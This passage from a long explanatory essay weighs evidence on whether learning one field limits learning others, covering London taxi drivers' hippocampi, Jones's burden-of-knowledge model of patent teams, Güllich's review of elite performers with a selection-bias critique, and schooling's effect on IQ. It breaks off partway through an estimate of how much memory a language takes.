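The gap between the first and last groups grew from 2.6 points to 3.8, an increase of about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers used a different drawing the second time, which may explain even this small change. Woollett found no significant change in any group when she compared people's scores with their own earlier ones. The trainees who failed also scored nearly as low as those who qualified, so perhaps men who apply to become taxi drivers are slightly worse at this test to begin with.

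The object test is better evidence that learning London made drivers worse at something else. Newly qualified drivers put back an average of 12.8 of the 16 objects after a delay, while the failed trainees and the men who had not trained both averaged about 13.7. But Woollett had not yet designed the test when the study began, so nobody knows how the three groups would have scored before training.

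Her thesis also includes a small study comparing ten retired drivers with ten drivers of similar age who were still working and ten retired men from other jobs. The retired drivers had less grey matter at the back of the hippocampus than the working drivers but more than the other men. On the complex figure, the retired drivers averaged 17.5, the working drivers 15.4 and the other men 21.8. In a video game that recreates central London, the retired drivers' routes were 11 percent longer than the ideal, compared with 6 percent for the working drivers.

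If larger studies confirmed this, the loss of learning ability would depend on keeping the skill in use, and people could recover some of that ability by letting the skill fade. This would resemble the upkeep in the lifetime budget, except that each maintained skill would take up learning ability as well as hours. But with ten men in a group, the retired drivers' advantage over the working ones on the figure could easily be chance. The other men also had higher verbal IQs than either group of drivers, which may account for some of their lead.

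### Why a city might take up room

The brain probably has enough room for the whole map. The area within six miles of Charing Cross is about 290 square kilometres. Recording the positions of both ends of a street to within ten metres takes about 43 bits, so 25,000 streets would take about 1.1 million bits. That is less than a tenth of the estimate for a chess grandmaster's patterns, and a negligible share of even the lowest estimate of the brain's capacity. Drivers must store much more than the ends of streets, but the total could be a thousand times larger and still use little of that capacity. Any shortage must be more local, in the hippocampus or in how its cells record new links.

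One of several possibilities Woollett and Maguire consider is that the smaller front part of the hippocampus is less efficient at forming associations. This does not fit the data well, because drivers' grey matter volume was unrelated to their scores on the tests they did poorly on, and the newly qualified drivers showed no shrinkage. The drivers' pattern also does not seem harmful in itself. *Cognitive mapping style relates to posterior–anterior hippocampal volume ratio* (Brunec, Robin and colleagues, 2019) cites findings that young adults with a relatively large back part have better recollection.

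Another possible explanation involves *long-term potentiation*, the lasting strengthening of connections between nerve cells thought to underlie much learning. Experiments on living brains found that widespread strengthening in a group of cells can prevent further strengthening. Learning London might push part of the hippocampus towards this limit, leaving less room for new links between things and places. Woollett favours an explanation of this kind for the object test, but attributes the trouble with the rebuilt area partly to interference from old memories. Maguire and Woollett also draw a comparison with ageing, in which established memories may come to dominate the hippocampus and make new ones harder to form.

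None of these accounts easily explains the Blackrock result. Learning a town means learning where things are, so a hippocampus with little room left should have made the drivers worse at it. Woollett's explanation is that a real town offers many cues, and that the drivers' practised way of learning routes more than made up for the shortage. That is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test, because the theory can then explain both good and bad performance. It also implies that the shortage has little effect on the kind of learning that drivers actually do.

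Drivers' memory scores did not fall with years on the job in either the 2006 or the 2009 study, as they should have if the shortage grew with experience. Woollett and Maguire speculate that the damage happens early, during training. Selection would produce the same pattern, and the figure scores from before training support that explanation.

### Other experts, and readers

Experts whose knowledge is less spatial do not seem to show the same changes. Woollett compared doctors with other people of similar age, sex and IQ and found no difference in grey matter anywhere in the brain. Memory champions do not have enlarged hippocampi either, according to the science writer Ed Yong, quoted in The Dish's *The Brains Of London Cabbies* (2011). Woollett suggests that the drivers' knowledge is unusual because it forms one connected map, while a doctor's may be closer to many separate sets of facts.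 If she is right, the knowledge used in most professions is more like a doctor's than a taxi driver's.

Hippocampal size explains little about even navigation ability in people other than London taxi drivers. *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?* reports no link between hippocampal volume and navigation in 90 ordinary people. Results are mixed, though, since *An association between human hippocampal volume and topographical memory* reports a link with memory for the layout of places in healthy young adults.

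Reading once seemed to be a much more common example of one skill displacing another. Writing is too recent for the brain to have evolved a region for reading it, so readers must reuse tissue that does something else. In 2010, Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues scanned adults in Brazil and Portugal who had learned to read as children, as adults or not at all. In the part of the left visual cortex that responds to written words, better readers responded slightly less to faces. Some researchers concluded that reading competes with face recognition for space.

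Later studies did not find the predicted loss. Alexis Hervais-Adelman and colleagues (2019) scanned adults in India who ranged from illiterate to fluent readers, and found that learning to read did not reduce the brain's response to faces or other objects. In 2021, Jeroen van Paridon and colleagues tested 97 people from similar backgrounds. Those who could read were better at visual recognition, even after allowing for general cognitive ability. Two skills can evidently share brain tissue without either getting worse, so a change on a brain scan is weak evidence that a skill has declined unless people also perform worse.

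Taxi drivers perform worse on a few tests. The object test is the most convincing because its result held up in a second group. But almost all this evidence comes from one laboratory, and all the volunteers in its main studies were men. The tests were also short, and nobody has taught taxi drivers a second profession, or even the whole of a second city, to see whether they take longer to learn it than other people.

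On present evidence, the drivers' disadvantage is mostly limited to learning where things go and, probably, learning changes to a map they already know. They needed about a third more rounds than other men to learn the places of 16 objects, so they learned this kind of material more slowly but could still learn it. A driver who retired to study contract law would spend most of his time on written arguments and cases. Taxi drivers did as well as other people on the tests closest to that work, such as recalling stories and reasoning.

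## Inventors and the growing amount there is to learn

Taxi drivers seem to keep most of the abilities they would need for a second profession, so a shortage of time may be a more common reason for staying in one field than the brain's limits. The history of science and technology comes close to a test of this. A century is too short for human brains to evolve much (though schooling and nutrition have improved), but the amount that a chemist or engineer must learn before adding anything new has probably grown a great deal in that time. If people have become more specialized, the likely cause is that they can learn a smaller share of what is known in a lifetime.

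In *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2005), the economist Benjamin Jones calls the growing amount there is to learn the *burden of knowledge*. People can inherit a house or a factory, but they have to learn everything for themselves. As discoveries accumulate, inventors can either study for longer or learn a narrower area and rely on colleagues for the rest. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor, which Ted Hoff conceived and developed with Stan Mazor. Neither knew how to turn the design into a working chip. The project fell behind and needed Federico Faggin, who was perhaps the only person in the world able to do this.

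### How the model works

Jones pictures knowledge as a circle, with electronics along one stretch, biochemistry along another, and so on. Knowledge has a depth *D*, which is the same all the way round. A future inventor picks a place on the circle and a breadth *b*, the share of the circle to learn. The amount to learn is *b* × *D*, and learning it costs

*E* = (*b* × *D*)^ε

where ε sets how steeply the cost rises with the amount. If ε is 1, learning twice as much costs twice as much.

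In the model, each person has a limited expected lifespan and chooses once, at the start, between an ordinary job and inventing. Inventors first pay for their education and then earn money from their ideas. Inventors with broader knowledge are more productive because they have more facts and methods to combine. They therefore keep broadening their knowledge until learning a little more would cost more than it would add to their lifetime income. An extended version of the model also counts the years in which students earn nothing.

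Each idea also requires expertise over some stretch of the circle, and the inventor may not have all of it. An idea that spans 0.3 of the circle requires one person with a breadth of 0.3, or three people with a breadth of 0.1 each. In the model, people can form teams freely, so any idea can go ahead. But teamwork makes up for only part of the loss, because people with narrower expertise still have fewer or less valuable ideas.

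As the economy grows, inventors earn more and spend a constant share of it on education. They would therefore study more even if there were no more to learn. Whether they also become narrower depends on how fast the depth of knowledge grows:

growth rate of *b* = (1/ε − δ) × *g*

Here *g* is the growth rate of productivity, and δ is the percentage by which depth rises when productivity rises by one percent. If ε is 1, breadth shrinks only when depth grows faster than productivity. If depth grows no faster than productivity, the extra study is enough to keep breadth from shrinking.

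The model makes six predictions, three about change over time and three about differences between fields. Jones tested them on 2.1 million American patents granted between 1975 and 1999.

| Prediction | What the patents showed |
|---|---|
| Education lengthens over time | Age at first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade |
| People specialise more, if depth grows fast enough | Solo inventors' chance of switching fields between patents fell by about 6% per decade |
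| Teams grow, under the same condition | Inventors per patent rose from 1.70 to 2.25 |
| Deeper fields have narrower specialists | Solo inventors with more knowledge behind their patents switched fields slightly less |
| Deeper fields have larger teams | Patents with more knowledge behind them had more inventors |
| Education is equally long in all fields | Average age at first patent was between 28.8 and 31.1 in all 36 fields |

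Jones looked up inventors' names and postcodes on a public birthday website to find their ages, and got 56,281 matches. The sample was not random, because patents listed postcodes only for inventors who had not yet signed over their rights. He measured field switching only among people who patented alone, because a team's patent does not show which member knew what. He estimated the depth of knowledge behind a patent by counting the patents it cites, the patents those cite, and so on.

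The trends over time are fairly convincing. Teams grew in all 36 technical fields, field switching fell in 34 and the age at first patent rose in 29. The differences between fields are weaker evidence. A patent with a citation count one standard deviation above average had only about 0.15 more inventors, and solo inventors of such patents were only one or two percentage points less likely to switch fields. Jones puts less weight on the switching result because people may stay in a field where discoveries are coming easily.

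The average ages could not differ much across fields because the comparison included only people aged 23 to 33 at their first patent, so their similarity is less striking than it looks. Across all fields, Jones found an average of 29.3 with this age range, 31.0 with ages 25 to 35, and 27.7 with ages 21 to 31, so the average depended largely on the range chosen.

### Nobel laureates and lost years of training

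The same delay appears among the most successful scientists. Jones (2008), in *Age and Great Invention*, studied 544 Nobel Prize winners and 286 inventors from almanacs of technology. Their average age at their great achievement rose by about six years over the twentieth century, partly because the population was ageing. After adjusting for this among the Americans, Jones estimated that active careers began at about 23 in 1900 and 31 in 2000, with no gain late in life to make up for the delay. If so, the ten-year rule can't hold in every period, because the preparation a field requires depends on when a person enters it.

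Jones used the world wars to test whether the years of training themselves matter, or whether people simply do better work when they are older. He looked at laureates who were between their first and final degrees when war broke out in 1914 or 1939. They had to make up the lost time to finish their final degrees, which came about two years later than would otherwise be expected. The Second World War group also made their great achievements two to three years later, but the First World War had little such effect.

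Longer training has other possible causes. Longer lives make study more worthwhile, but a ten-year-old in 1900 could already expect to live past 60, and few great achievements come after that age. Scientists may need more years to build the reputation that wins grants, but economics laureates have also become older, and they seldom need large grants. To separate a growing burden from causes like these, Jones combines training with breadth. If people study for longer and still end up narrower, he argues, there must be more to learn. Taking the cost of learning as proportional to the amount,

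*D* = *E* ÷ *b*

If training grew from ten years to eleven while breadth fell by a tenth, depth would have risen by about 22 percent.

This assumes that people spend the extra years learning. Training could also lengthen because employers and universities demand more credentials, even if people learn no more. Breadth could shrink because email and cheap travel make it easier to work with distant specialists, so that people gain more from dividing the work. Both could happen even if *D* had not changed, and patent trends alone cannot rule out this combination.

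### When Soviet mathematics reached the West

Better evidence comes from a sudden jump in the amount to learn. The Soviet Union was a world leader in several areas of mathematics, but its government kept most researchers from travelling or publishing abroad. Around 1990, their work became widely available. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years when a Soviet colleague told him that Soviet scientists had done extensive work on such problems.

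In *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2013) compared the three areas of theoretical mathematics where Soviet researchers had been strongest with the three where they had been weakest, leaving out papers with Soviet authors. In the strong areas, the average number of authors per paper rose from 1.34 in the two decades before 1990 to 1.78 in the two decades after, while in the weak areas it rose from 1.26 to 1.55. After adjusting for other differences, they estimated that teams had grown about 8 percent more in the strong areas.

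Mathematicians in those areas also became more specialised. The number of sub-areas in which they had published over the previous five years fell by 7 percent relative to the weak areas. When Agrawal and colleagues followed the same individuals over time, the relative fall was only 1 percent, but mathematicians who entered the field after 1990 were 6 percent narrower than earlier newcomers. So most of the change probably came from newcomers choosing narrower areas, as one would expect if people decide how broadly to study at the start of a career.

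Costlier laboratories cannot explain this, because mathematics needs little equipment. Email made collaboration easier, but there is no obvious reason it would have helped more in partial differential equations than in abstract harmonic analysis. Soviet mathematicians who emigrated competed with local ones for jobs, but that is unlikely to be the full explanation. Few of them moved to Japan, yet teams also grew more in the strong areas in Japanese journals.

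The result still has weaknesses. The gap in team size began to open after 1990 but took about eight years to become statistically significant. When Agrawal and colleagues ranked all 33 areas instead of comparing groups, the effect was in the same direction but no longer significant. They kept the main finding in the published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016).

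Longer-term trends in mathematics are also consistent with a growing amount to learn. Brendel et al. (2019), in *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, followed 48,851 researchers over 64 years of publications in ten leading journals. Researchers were increasingly older when they first published in one of these journals, and they worked with more co-authors. Those who wrote alone cited more earlier work.

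### New theories that replace old ones

Critics object that a good theory can make much of the accumulated knowledge in a field unnecessary. Their usual example is astronomy. In Ptolemy's system, planets moved on circles upon circles around the Earth, and a fifteenth-century astronomer might spend a lifetime mastering the details. Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, and Kepler later replaced the circles with ellipses. After that, a newcomer could improve astronomy without learning most of the old system. If such compression is common, the narrowing of researchers may have more to do with cautious funders and a growing number of academic hurdles than with the amount there is to learn.

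Jones's model allows for compression, since depth can fall as well as rise, and his data on laureates include a case of it. In the early twentieth century, quantum mechanics replaced much of the existing theory in physics. Physics laureates began to finish their doctorates and make their discoveries at younger ages, which reached their lowest point in the late 1920s and then rose again. Chemistry and medicine had no such dip. Longer lives and stricter credentials cannot easily explain why ages fell in one science while its theories were changing. But Jones infers from the generally rising ages that such revolutions are rare.

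New theories often leave the old ones in use, too. Physics students still begin with Newton, whose mechanics works very well for most purposes. Whoever develops a new theory usually has to understand the old one well enough to show where it fails, so the new theory saves learning time mainly for later generations.

Tools also reduce how much a person has to learn. A software entrepreneur can buy a laptop without learning how to design its chips, and so benefits from the chip designers' specialisation without joining a larger team. Academic hurdles cannot fully explain why inventors' teams grew and their ages rose, since both changes appear in company patents as well as in those from universities and governments.

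### Teams since 2010 and the arrival of AI tools

More recent data fit the model less well. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?*, analysed 47,959 papers from six fields. Between 2010 and 2022, teams grew by about 37 percent and the range of topics within a paper shrank slightly, but established researchers did not become measurably narrower. Zeng and colleagues, cited in *Return of the solo author* (2026), report that scientists increasingly switch between topics.

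The difference may come partly from how researchers measure breadth. Nee and colleagues judged it by the topics of a person's earlier papers, including coauthored ones. A statistician who helps a cardiology team gets credit for cardiology, so larger teams can make their members look broader than they are. Jones avoided this problem by studying solo inventors. Switching topics within a field is also easier than mastering a second field.

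Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, language models have offered another substitute for breadth. In the circle model, they can fill the role of a teammate who has the knowledge a person lacks. A person using one may be able to work across more fields without becoming an expert in them.

So far the evidence is mixed:

- *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) reports that fewer researchers now share each task and that members specialise more within their teams, mainly in newly formed ones.
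- *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) reports that scientists explore a broader range of fields and work with more generalists, and suggests that AI partly replaces collaborators.
- *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?* (2026) cites studies that found smaller teams among authors who are not native English speakers and a rebound in papers with a single author, but also one that found AI-related resources moving to larger teams.

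Nee and colleagues found no systematic break from earlier trends in 2023–2025, and subfields that already used more AI did not clearly change more than others. It is too early to expect a clear answer, because there are only three years of papers and many came from projects that began before the tools existed. Smaller teams would also be poor evidence that individuals know more, since one person with a language model may be doing the work of two specialists.

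### Short of time or out of room?

At the start of his 2005 paper, Jones lists three limits on a learner: the rate of learning, capacity and time. His equations include a cost of learning and a limited life, but no limit on how much a person can store. A storage limit could also make people narrower. If a brain could hold only a fixed amount, breadth times depth (*b* × *D*) could not exceed it, and a person with a full brain would have to halve their breadth whenever depth doubled.

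Longer training counts against limited memory as the main explanation. A person whose memory was full would gain nothing from more years of study. Yet inventors and scientists now start their careers later, and if they spend at least part of the extra time learning, they know more in total than their predecessors did. Most of those predecessors, then, were evidently not at the limit of what they could store.

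Interference is harder to rule out, because people would also need longer training if old knowledge slowed their learning. Studies of people who change direction do not settle the question. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) describes evidence that scientists' work has less impact the further they move from their earlier research. They may have had too little time to learn the new area, or old habits may be getting in their way. The evaluator also suggests the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer as possible explanations.

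The model's prediction for the person with 500 healthy years is very optimistic. If ε is 1 and the economy is not growing, someone who lives ten times as long earns ten times as much, spends ten times as much on learning and covers ten times as much of the circle, up to the whole of it. But the model has no forgetting, interference or storage limit, so it assumes that only time limits how much such a person can learn. The people in Jones's data added less than a decade to their training. This is good evidence that time limits breadth in a normal career, but a capacity limit could still appear after a century or two of study.

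## Top performers who practised several fields

If a person's lifetime learning time is fixed, an hour spent on one field is lost to every other. Suppose swimming takes 10,000 hours to master. A swimmer who also plays tennis for 1,000 hours will master swimming 1,000 hours later. The tennis makes up for this delay only if it reduces the swimming practice needed by at least a tenth. Experiments on chess, music and memory training give little reason to expect such a saving. But several studies of the world's best performers have found that they spent more time on other fields than their closest rivals did, which suggests that the time may not be lost.

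### Champions who started slowly

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) is the largest collection of such evidence. It reviews 19 datasets on 34,839 adults who had reached international level, including Olympic champions, Nobel laureates, composers and chess players. It compares the best in the world with people just below them, rather than experts with beginners. In sport, for example, it compares international medallists and others in the world's top ten with athletes who were among the best only in their own country.

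| How the very best differed from the next best | Sport | Science | Music | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More practice in other disciplines | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.39 | no data |
| Slower early progress | 0.43 | 0.41 | no data | 0.56 |

The figures are differences in standard deviations, and 0.5 is a moderate difference. If practice hours follow a bell curve, it means that a randomly chosen world-class athlete would have spent more hours practising other sports than a randomly chosen national-class athlete about 64 percent of the time.

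World-class athletes had practised two other sports, on average, over nine years of childhood and adolescence. They had also started their main sport later than national-class athletes and practised it less. The best junior athletes, by contrast, had started early and concentrated on one sport.

The science data include a comparison of 45 German Nobel laureates with 307 winners of Germany's highest national science award. The laureates had studied and worked in more disciplines, but they were less likely to have held a scholarship as students and took longer to become professors. Another study compared the hobbies and outside occupations of 510 Nobel laureates with those of 2,900 scientists honoured by the Royal Society or the American National Academy of Sciences. The laureates had more pursuits outside science, including music, art and crafts, with an average of two each. But biographers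 probably write more about laureates than about other eminent scientists, so more of the laureates' hobbies may be on record.

The chess result comes from only 24 players. Those who ranked in the world's top three between 2015 and 2024 peaked 48 Elo points higher than those who ranked fourth to tenth, but at age 14 they had been rated 62 points lower.

Few of these people were experts in several fields, so the findings concern transfer and say little about accumulation.

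### Why other fields might help

Güllich and colleagues offer three hypotheses, only one of which involves transfer. The *search-and-match hypothesis* is that people who try several fields are more likely to find one that suits them. The *limited-risks hypothesis* is that they are less likely to burn out, get injured or get stuck in a field they no longer enjoy. If either of these is right, a swimmer could benefit from having played tennis even if tennis taught her nothing useful for swimming.

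The *enhanced-learning-capital hypothesis* does involve transfer, specifically of how to learn. According to this hypothesis, people who have met many kinds of task and teaching become more flexible thinkers and better learners, partly because they find out which ways of learning work for them. The content explanation is compatible with some transfer of this kind. For example, the second runner whom Chase and Ericsson trained to memorise digits progressed faster than SF because he already had a method.

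Güllich and colleagues say that the other disciplines need not resemble the main one. If the benefit came from shared knowledge or movements, similar disciplines should help more. An earlier meta-analysis of 6,096 athletes, *What Makes a Champion?*, found that practice with a coach in other sports predicted world-class performance, while informal games had negligible effects. This fits the idea that athletes learn how to train, since they are more likely to learn that from a coach than from informal games. But a child who joins a team also gets a better idea of whether the sport suits her, so the result is compatible with search-and-match.

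### Nine hundred operas

The music figure comes from Simonton's *Creative development as acquired expertise*, which examined all 911 surviving operas by 59 composers, each of whom had written at least one that entered the standard repertoire. Simonton scored each opera's success by how often companies had recorded and performed it and how much space it received in reference books. For each opera, he also counted how many works of various kinds the composer had written by that point.

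| Works the composer had written so far | Correlation with an opera's success | After adjusting for age, language and other factors |
|---|---|---|
| Operas in the same genre | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Operas in all genres | −0.18 | −0.06 |
| Music of every kind | +0.10 | +0.17 |

The more comic operas a composer had already written, the less successful his later ones tended to be. Experience with other kinds of opera did not help either. Success rose only with the total number of compositions, which included symphonies and chamber music. Simonton suggests that composers can overtrain in a genre and that working in other forms counteracts this, much as cross-training does for athletes.

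All these links are weak, and none of the measures accounts for even 4 percent of the variation in success. Among composers who had written the same number of works, those who had been writing operas for longer tended to write better ones. So part of the penalty for writing many operas may have come from writing them too quickly.

The choice of composers is a more serious problem. Beethoven, Bartók and Borodin each have one opera in the sample, included only because it succeeded, while symphonists whose only opera failed are missing. Donizetti has 69 operas in the sample, including his failures. Composers who wrote few operas and much other music would therefore look unusually successful at opera even if writing symphonies had taught them nothing about it.

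### How selection can mislead

Critics made a similar complaint about the review by Güllich and colleagues soon after it appeared. In a post excerpted on bubbles.town, the computer scientist Alex Dimakis accuses them of two mistakes, the base-rate fallacy and Berkson's paradox.

The base-rate objection concerns the finding by Güllich and colleagues that elite juniors and elite adults are nearly 90 percent different people. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 young athletes reach international junior championships. In the sports data, 18 percent of such juniors later reached international senior championships, and they made up 28 percent of the athletes who competed there. So 180 of the 1,000 juniors succeed as adults, along with about 460 of the other 99,000 athletes. Roughly 1,460 people reach at least one of the two levels and only 180 reach both, so nearly 90 percent reach just one. Yet a junior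 international has an 18 percent chance of adult success, while everyone else has a chance of less than half a percent. Güllich and colleagues acknowledge this, and put the odds for elite juniors at about 49 times those of other athletes. Early success therefore greatly raises an athlete's chance of adult success, although most elite adults were not elite juniors.

*Berkson's paradox* is that two unrelated traits can appear negatively correlated among people who needed at least one of them to get into the sample. Downey's *Jumping to Conclusions* gives the example of volleyball players. Height and jumping ability are unrelated in the general population, but a short person who can't jump is unlikely to play competitively, so the shorter competitive players tend to be better jumpers. Marginal Revolution's *How to rise to the very top?* suggests that the paradox may also apply to Güllich and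 colleagues' review, noting that short players seem to do well in American professional basketball, though nobody concludes from this that being short helps.

In a small example, 900 athletes each have a score of 1, 2 or 3 for childhood practice in their sport and another for talent. The two scores are unrelated, and there are 100 athletes with each of the nine combinations. Adult performance is the sum of the two scores, and an athlete needs a total of at least 5 to be world-class.

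| Practice score | Average talent, all 900 athletes | Average talent, the 300 world-class athletes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | nobody qualifies |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

Practice and talent both improve performance, and neither affects the other. The correlation between them is zero overall but −0.5 among world-class athletes, so the world-class athletes who practised more are less talented on average.

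Selecting people by adult performance alone makes practice look less important, but it doesn't explain why the very best practised their main sport less than the next best. In the example, the athletes with a total of 6 all have the top practice score, while those with a total of 5 average 2.5. For practice to look harmful, childhood practice must also affect who stays in the sport.

Suppose that a total of 4 is enough to compete at national level. Three combinations give this total, but only the athletes with the top practice score win places at youth academies, and the rest give up as teenagers. The average practice score is then 3 in the national-class group and about 2.7 in the world-class group. The best athletes have practised less than the next best, although practice helped everyone. Children who practise one sport heavily have less time for others, so the best would probably also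 have played other sports more, even if those sports didn't help them.

The behavioural geneticist Michel Nivard, quoted in Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), similarly showed that early and adult performance can be positively correlated in the whole population but negatively correlated among the elite. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* supports this with simulations and data that follow chess players and athletes over time. According to its abstract, the size of the distortion depends strongly on who remains in the sample and how narrowly researchers define the elite.

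Güllich and colleagues anticipated statistical objections based on restriction of range (the best performers differ too little for correlations to show up clearly) and regression to the mean (extreme results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones). They replied that neither could explain why early and later performance were negatively related, or why the same kinds of practice predicted junior and adult success in opposite ways. This is a reasonable reply, since both effects would normally weaken a relationship without reversing it. But it does not answer Berkson's paradox, because the kind of selection in the example can reverse a relationship.

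Nobody has shown that selection accounts for the whole pattern, and the review may describe the world's best performers accurately. Its advice is harder to defend. Güllich and colleagues suggest that young footballers should swap some training sessions for another sport, and that around two extra disciplines may be a good number. To test this, researchers would have to follow everyone who started, including those who gave up, and preferably assign some of them to other sports at random. Even without selection, variety might be a sign of ability rather than a cause, because a gifted child is more likely to get onto several teams.

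### An extra year of school

Changes in school-leaving age come closer to a real experiment. Pupils practise many fields at school, and when a government raises the leaving age, some get another year of this practice whether or not they are gifted. *The causal effects of education on adult health, mortality and income* describes the 1972 British reform that raised the age from 15 to 16. Parents could not have foreseen the change when they conceived their children, so pupils born just before the cutoff should be much like those born just after it.

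Most pupils would have stayed in school anyway, so researchers have to scale up the difference between the two groups. If a reform adds half a year of schooling on average and raises the average IQ score by one point, the estimated effect is two points per year of schooling. This assumes that the reform affected scores only by keeping pupils in school longer.

Between 1955 and 1972, Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine. The reform was particularly useful for studying how schooling affects IQ because it reached different districts at different times. Men took an intelligence test for military service at about 19, and results for more than 100,000 of them gave an estimated gain of 3.7 IQ points for each extra year of school.

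*How much does education improve intelligence?* (Ritchie and Tucker-Drob, 2018) combined this study with others, covering more than 600,000 people. Some studies used changes in education policy. Others compared adults who had stayed in education for different lengths of time, adjusting for their scores on an earlier test. A third set of studies used birthday cut-offs for starting school, which put children of nearly the same age in different school years.

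| Method | IQ points per extra year | After correcting for publication bias |
|---|---|---|
| Allowing for an earlier test score | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Changes in education policy | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Birthday cut-offs | 5.2 | 4.2 |

The estimates from birthday cut-offs are the largest, but they come from children aged about ten. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no studies checking whether those gains lasted into adulthood. The gains from policy changes seem to last, because they were no smaller in people of about 70 than in 18-year-olds. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* used genetic differences between people to estimate a similar effect, about 2.4 points a year.

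The estimates that rely on an earlier test are the least secure. If that test measured ability imperfectly and brighter pupils stayed in education longer, education would look more effective than it was. *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* finds that the apparent benefit of higher education shrinks once researchers allow for this error. The policy studies avoid the problem, but they apply only to pupils who would otherwise have left as early as the law allowed. *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* points out that a further year might do less for people who have already had many, a group that includes most future experts.

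### One general gain or many separate ones

A higher IQ score does not by itself show that school improves general ability. An IQ test combines several kinds of task, and a pupil who learns more words and gets better at remembering stories will score higher even if nothing else changes.

Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, tried to separate these possibilities. They used data on 1,091 people in Scotland. Most had taken an intelligence test at 11, and all had a follow-up at about 70 that included ten tests. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency as a *general factor*. If education raised the general factor, scores should rise on all ten tests, with the largest rises on the tests that depend most on that factor.

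Ritchie and colleagues compared three statistical models, in which education affected test scores only through the general factor, only through direct effects on particular tests, or in both ways. The model with only direct effects fitted best. People with more education did better than their childhood scores predicted on seven of the ten tests, with the largest difference on recalling stories. They did no better on the other three, which test working memory: repeating digits backwards, reordering letters and numbers, and remembering a sequence of positions.

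This study also relies on an earlier test, so it is weaker evidence than a school reform that education caused the differences. But if the test at 11 had missed some of the brighter pupils' ability, education would have appeared to raise the general factor, so this error cannot easily explain why the skill-by-skill model fitted best.

A later study, *Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022), found instead that schooling improved working memory as well as knowledge and reasoning in 6,567 children aged 9 to 11. This gain may fade over sixty years. Improvement on every type of test would also fit either account, since school could be teaching each skill separately. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob said they could not settle the question because most of the studies they analysed looked at individual tests rather than the general factor.

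Whether the gain from schooling is general may make little practical difference to expertise. If the whole gain of 2.1 IQ points from a policy change were general, it would amount to 0.14 standard deviations of intelligence. If the correlation of 0.24 between intelligence and chess skill is also causal, an extra year of school would raise chess skill by about 0.03 standard deviations. A young player would almost certainly gain more by spending the year on chess.

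Pupils also spend much of the extra year reading, calculating and sitting tests, which may produce the gain regardless of how many subjects they study. The reforms changed how long pupils stayed in school, so their results cannot separate the effect of variety from that of more schooling. A fairer test would keep the length of schooling the same and vary the number of subjects.

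## Many languages in one person and in one network

Researchers can change how many parameters an artificial neural network has, or how much text it trains on, while keeping the other fixed. They cannot do this with people. A school cannot easily change how many subjects a pupil takes without changing much else. Similarly, someone who speaks ten languages has usually studied for more hours than someone who speaks one, and may also have a better memory or have started younger.

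Languages are useful for comparing people with networks because both learn them. But languages overlap more than professional fields do. Spanish and Portuguese share much of their vocabulary, and speakers of any two languages talk about many of the same things. If learning many languages makes a learner less skilled in each, learning many unrelated fields would probably reduce skill more.

### Polyglots in the scanner

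Jouravlev, Mineroff and colleagues (2021), in *The Small and Efficient Language Network of Polyglots and Hyper-polyglots*, scanned 17 native English speakers who knew between 5 and 55 languages. Nine of them were *hyperpolyglots*, people with some knowledge of at least ten languages. The participants read English sentences and lists of made-up words, and the researchers measured how much more strongly the sentences activated the brain's language network, a group of regions mainly on the left side, than the made-up words did. They compared the results with those of 17 people of similar age and IQ who spoke only English.

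The polyglots' language network was smaller and less active, by roughly one and a half standard deviations. Two other brain networks, which support functions such as reasoning and recollection, showed no difference. Jouravlev and colleagues suspect that learning many languages makes the brain process language more efficiently. But nobody scanned these people before they became polyglots, so their language networks may already have been efficient. The researchers also didn't test how well anyone understood the sentences, so they couldn't check whether less activity meant better reading.

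Saima Malik-Moraleda and colleagues scanned a larger group of 34 polyglots for *Functional characterization of the language network of polyglots and hyperpolyglots*. Every language activated the same network, including languages the person did not know. The better someone knew a foreign language, the more strongly the network responded. The native language was the exception. The response to it was about 25 percent weaker on average than to other languages they knew, according to VOA Learning English.

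So a tenth language seems to use the same brain tissue as the other nine rather than a new region, much as a language model uses the same parameters for French and Japanese.

The polyglots rated their skill in each language out of 20, with 20 for native ability and 16 or more for advanced, which gives a rough idea of how much they had learned. The averages fell from 20 for the native language to 17.7 for the second, 15.8 for the third, 12.5 for the fourth and 9.9 for the fifth. The scores had to fall because the languages were listed from each person's best to their worst, so the decline doesn't by itself show that learning more languages limits skill in each.

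One person with 55 languages rated only three as advanced, including English, and gave 29 a score of four or five. Another, with 29 languages, rated eight as advanced, including Mandarin, Indonesian and three related Native American languages. People can evidently learn several languages to a high level, but those who add dozens more learn most of them only at a basic level. A shortage of learning time would produce this pattern. According to Brain & Life, many polyglots say they find languages difficult and spend hours every week practising.

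Earlier languages may also help people learn a new one. Umejima, Flynn and Sakai (2021), in *Enhanced activations in syntax-related regions for multilinguals while acquiring a new language*, taught people some Kazakh. Multilingual people who were better at their second and third languages needed fewer attempts to learn Kazakh sound patterns. Their earlier languages may have helped them, or a talent for languages may have helped them learn all of them quickly.

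### How much room a language takes

Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimated how much an adult English speaker has to remember. For each part of the language, they estimated how many bits are needed to pick out the correct version from all the plausible ones. They assumed a vocabulary of 40,000 words and idioms.

| Part of the language | Bits (best guess) |
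|---|---|
| Speech sounds | 750 |
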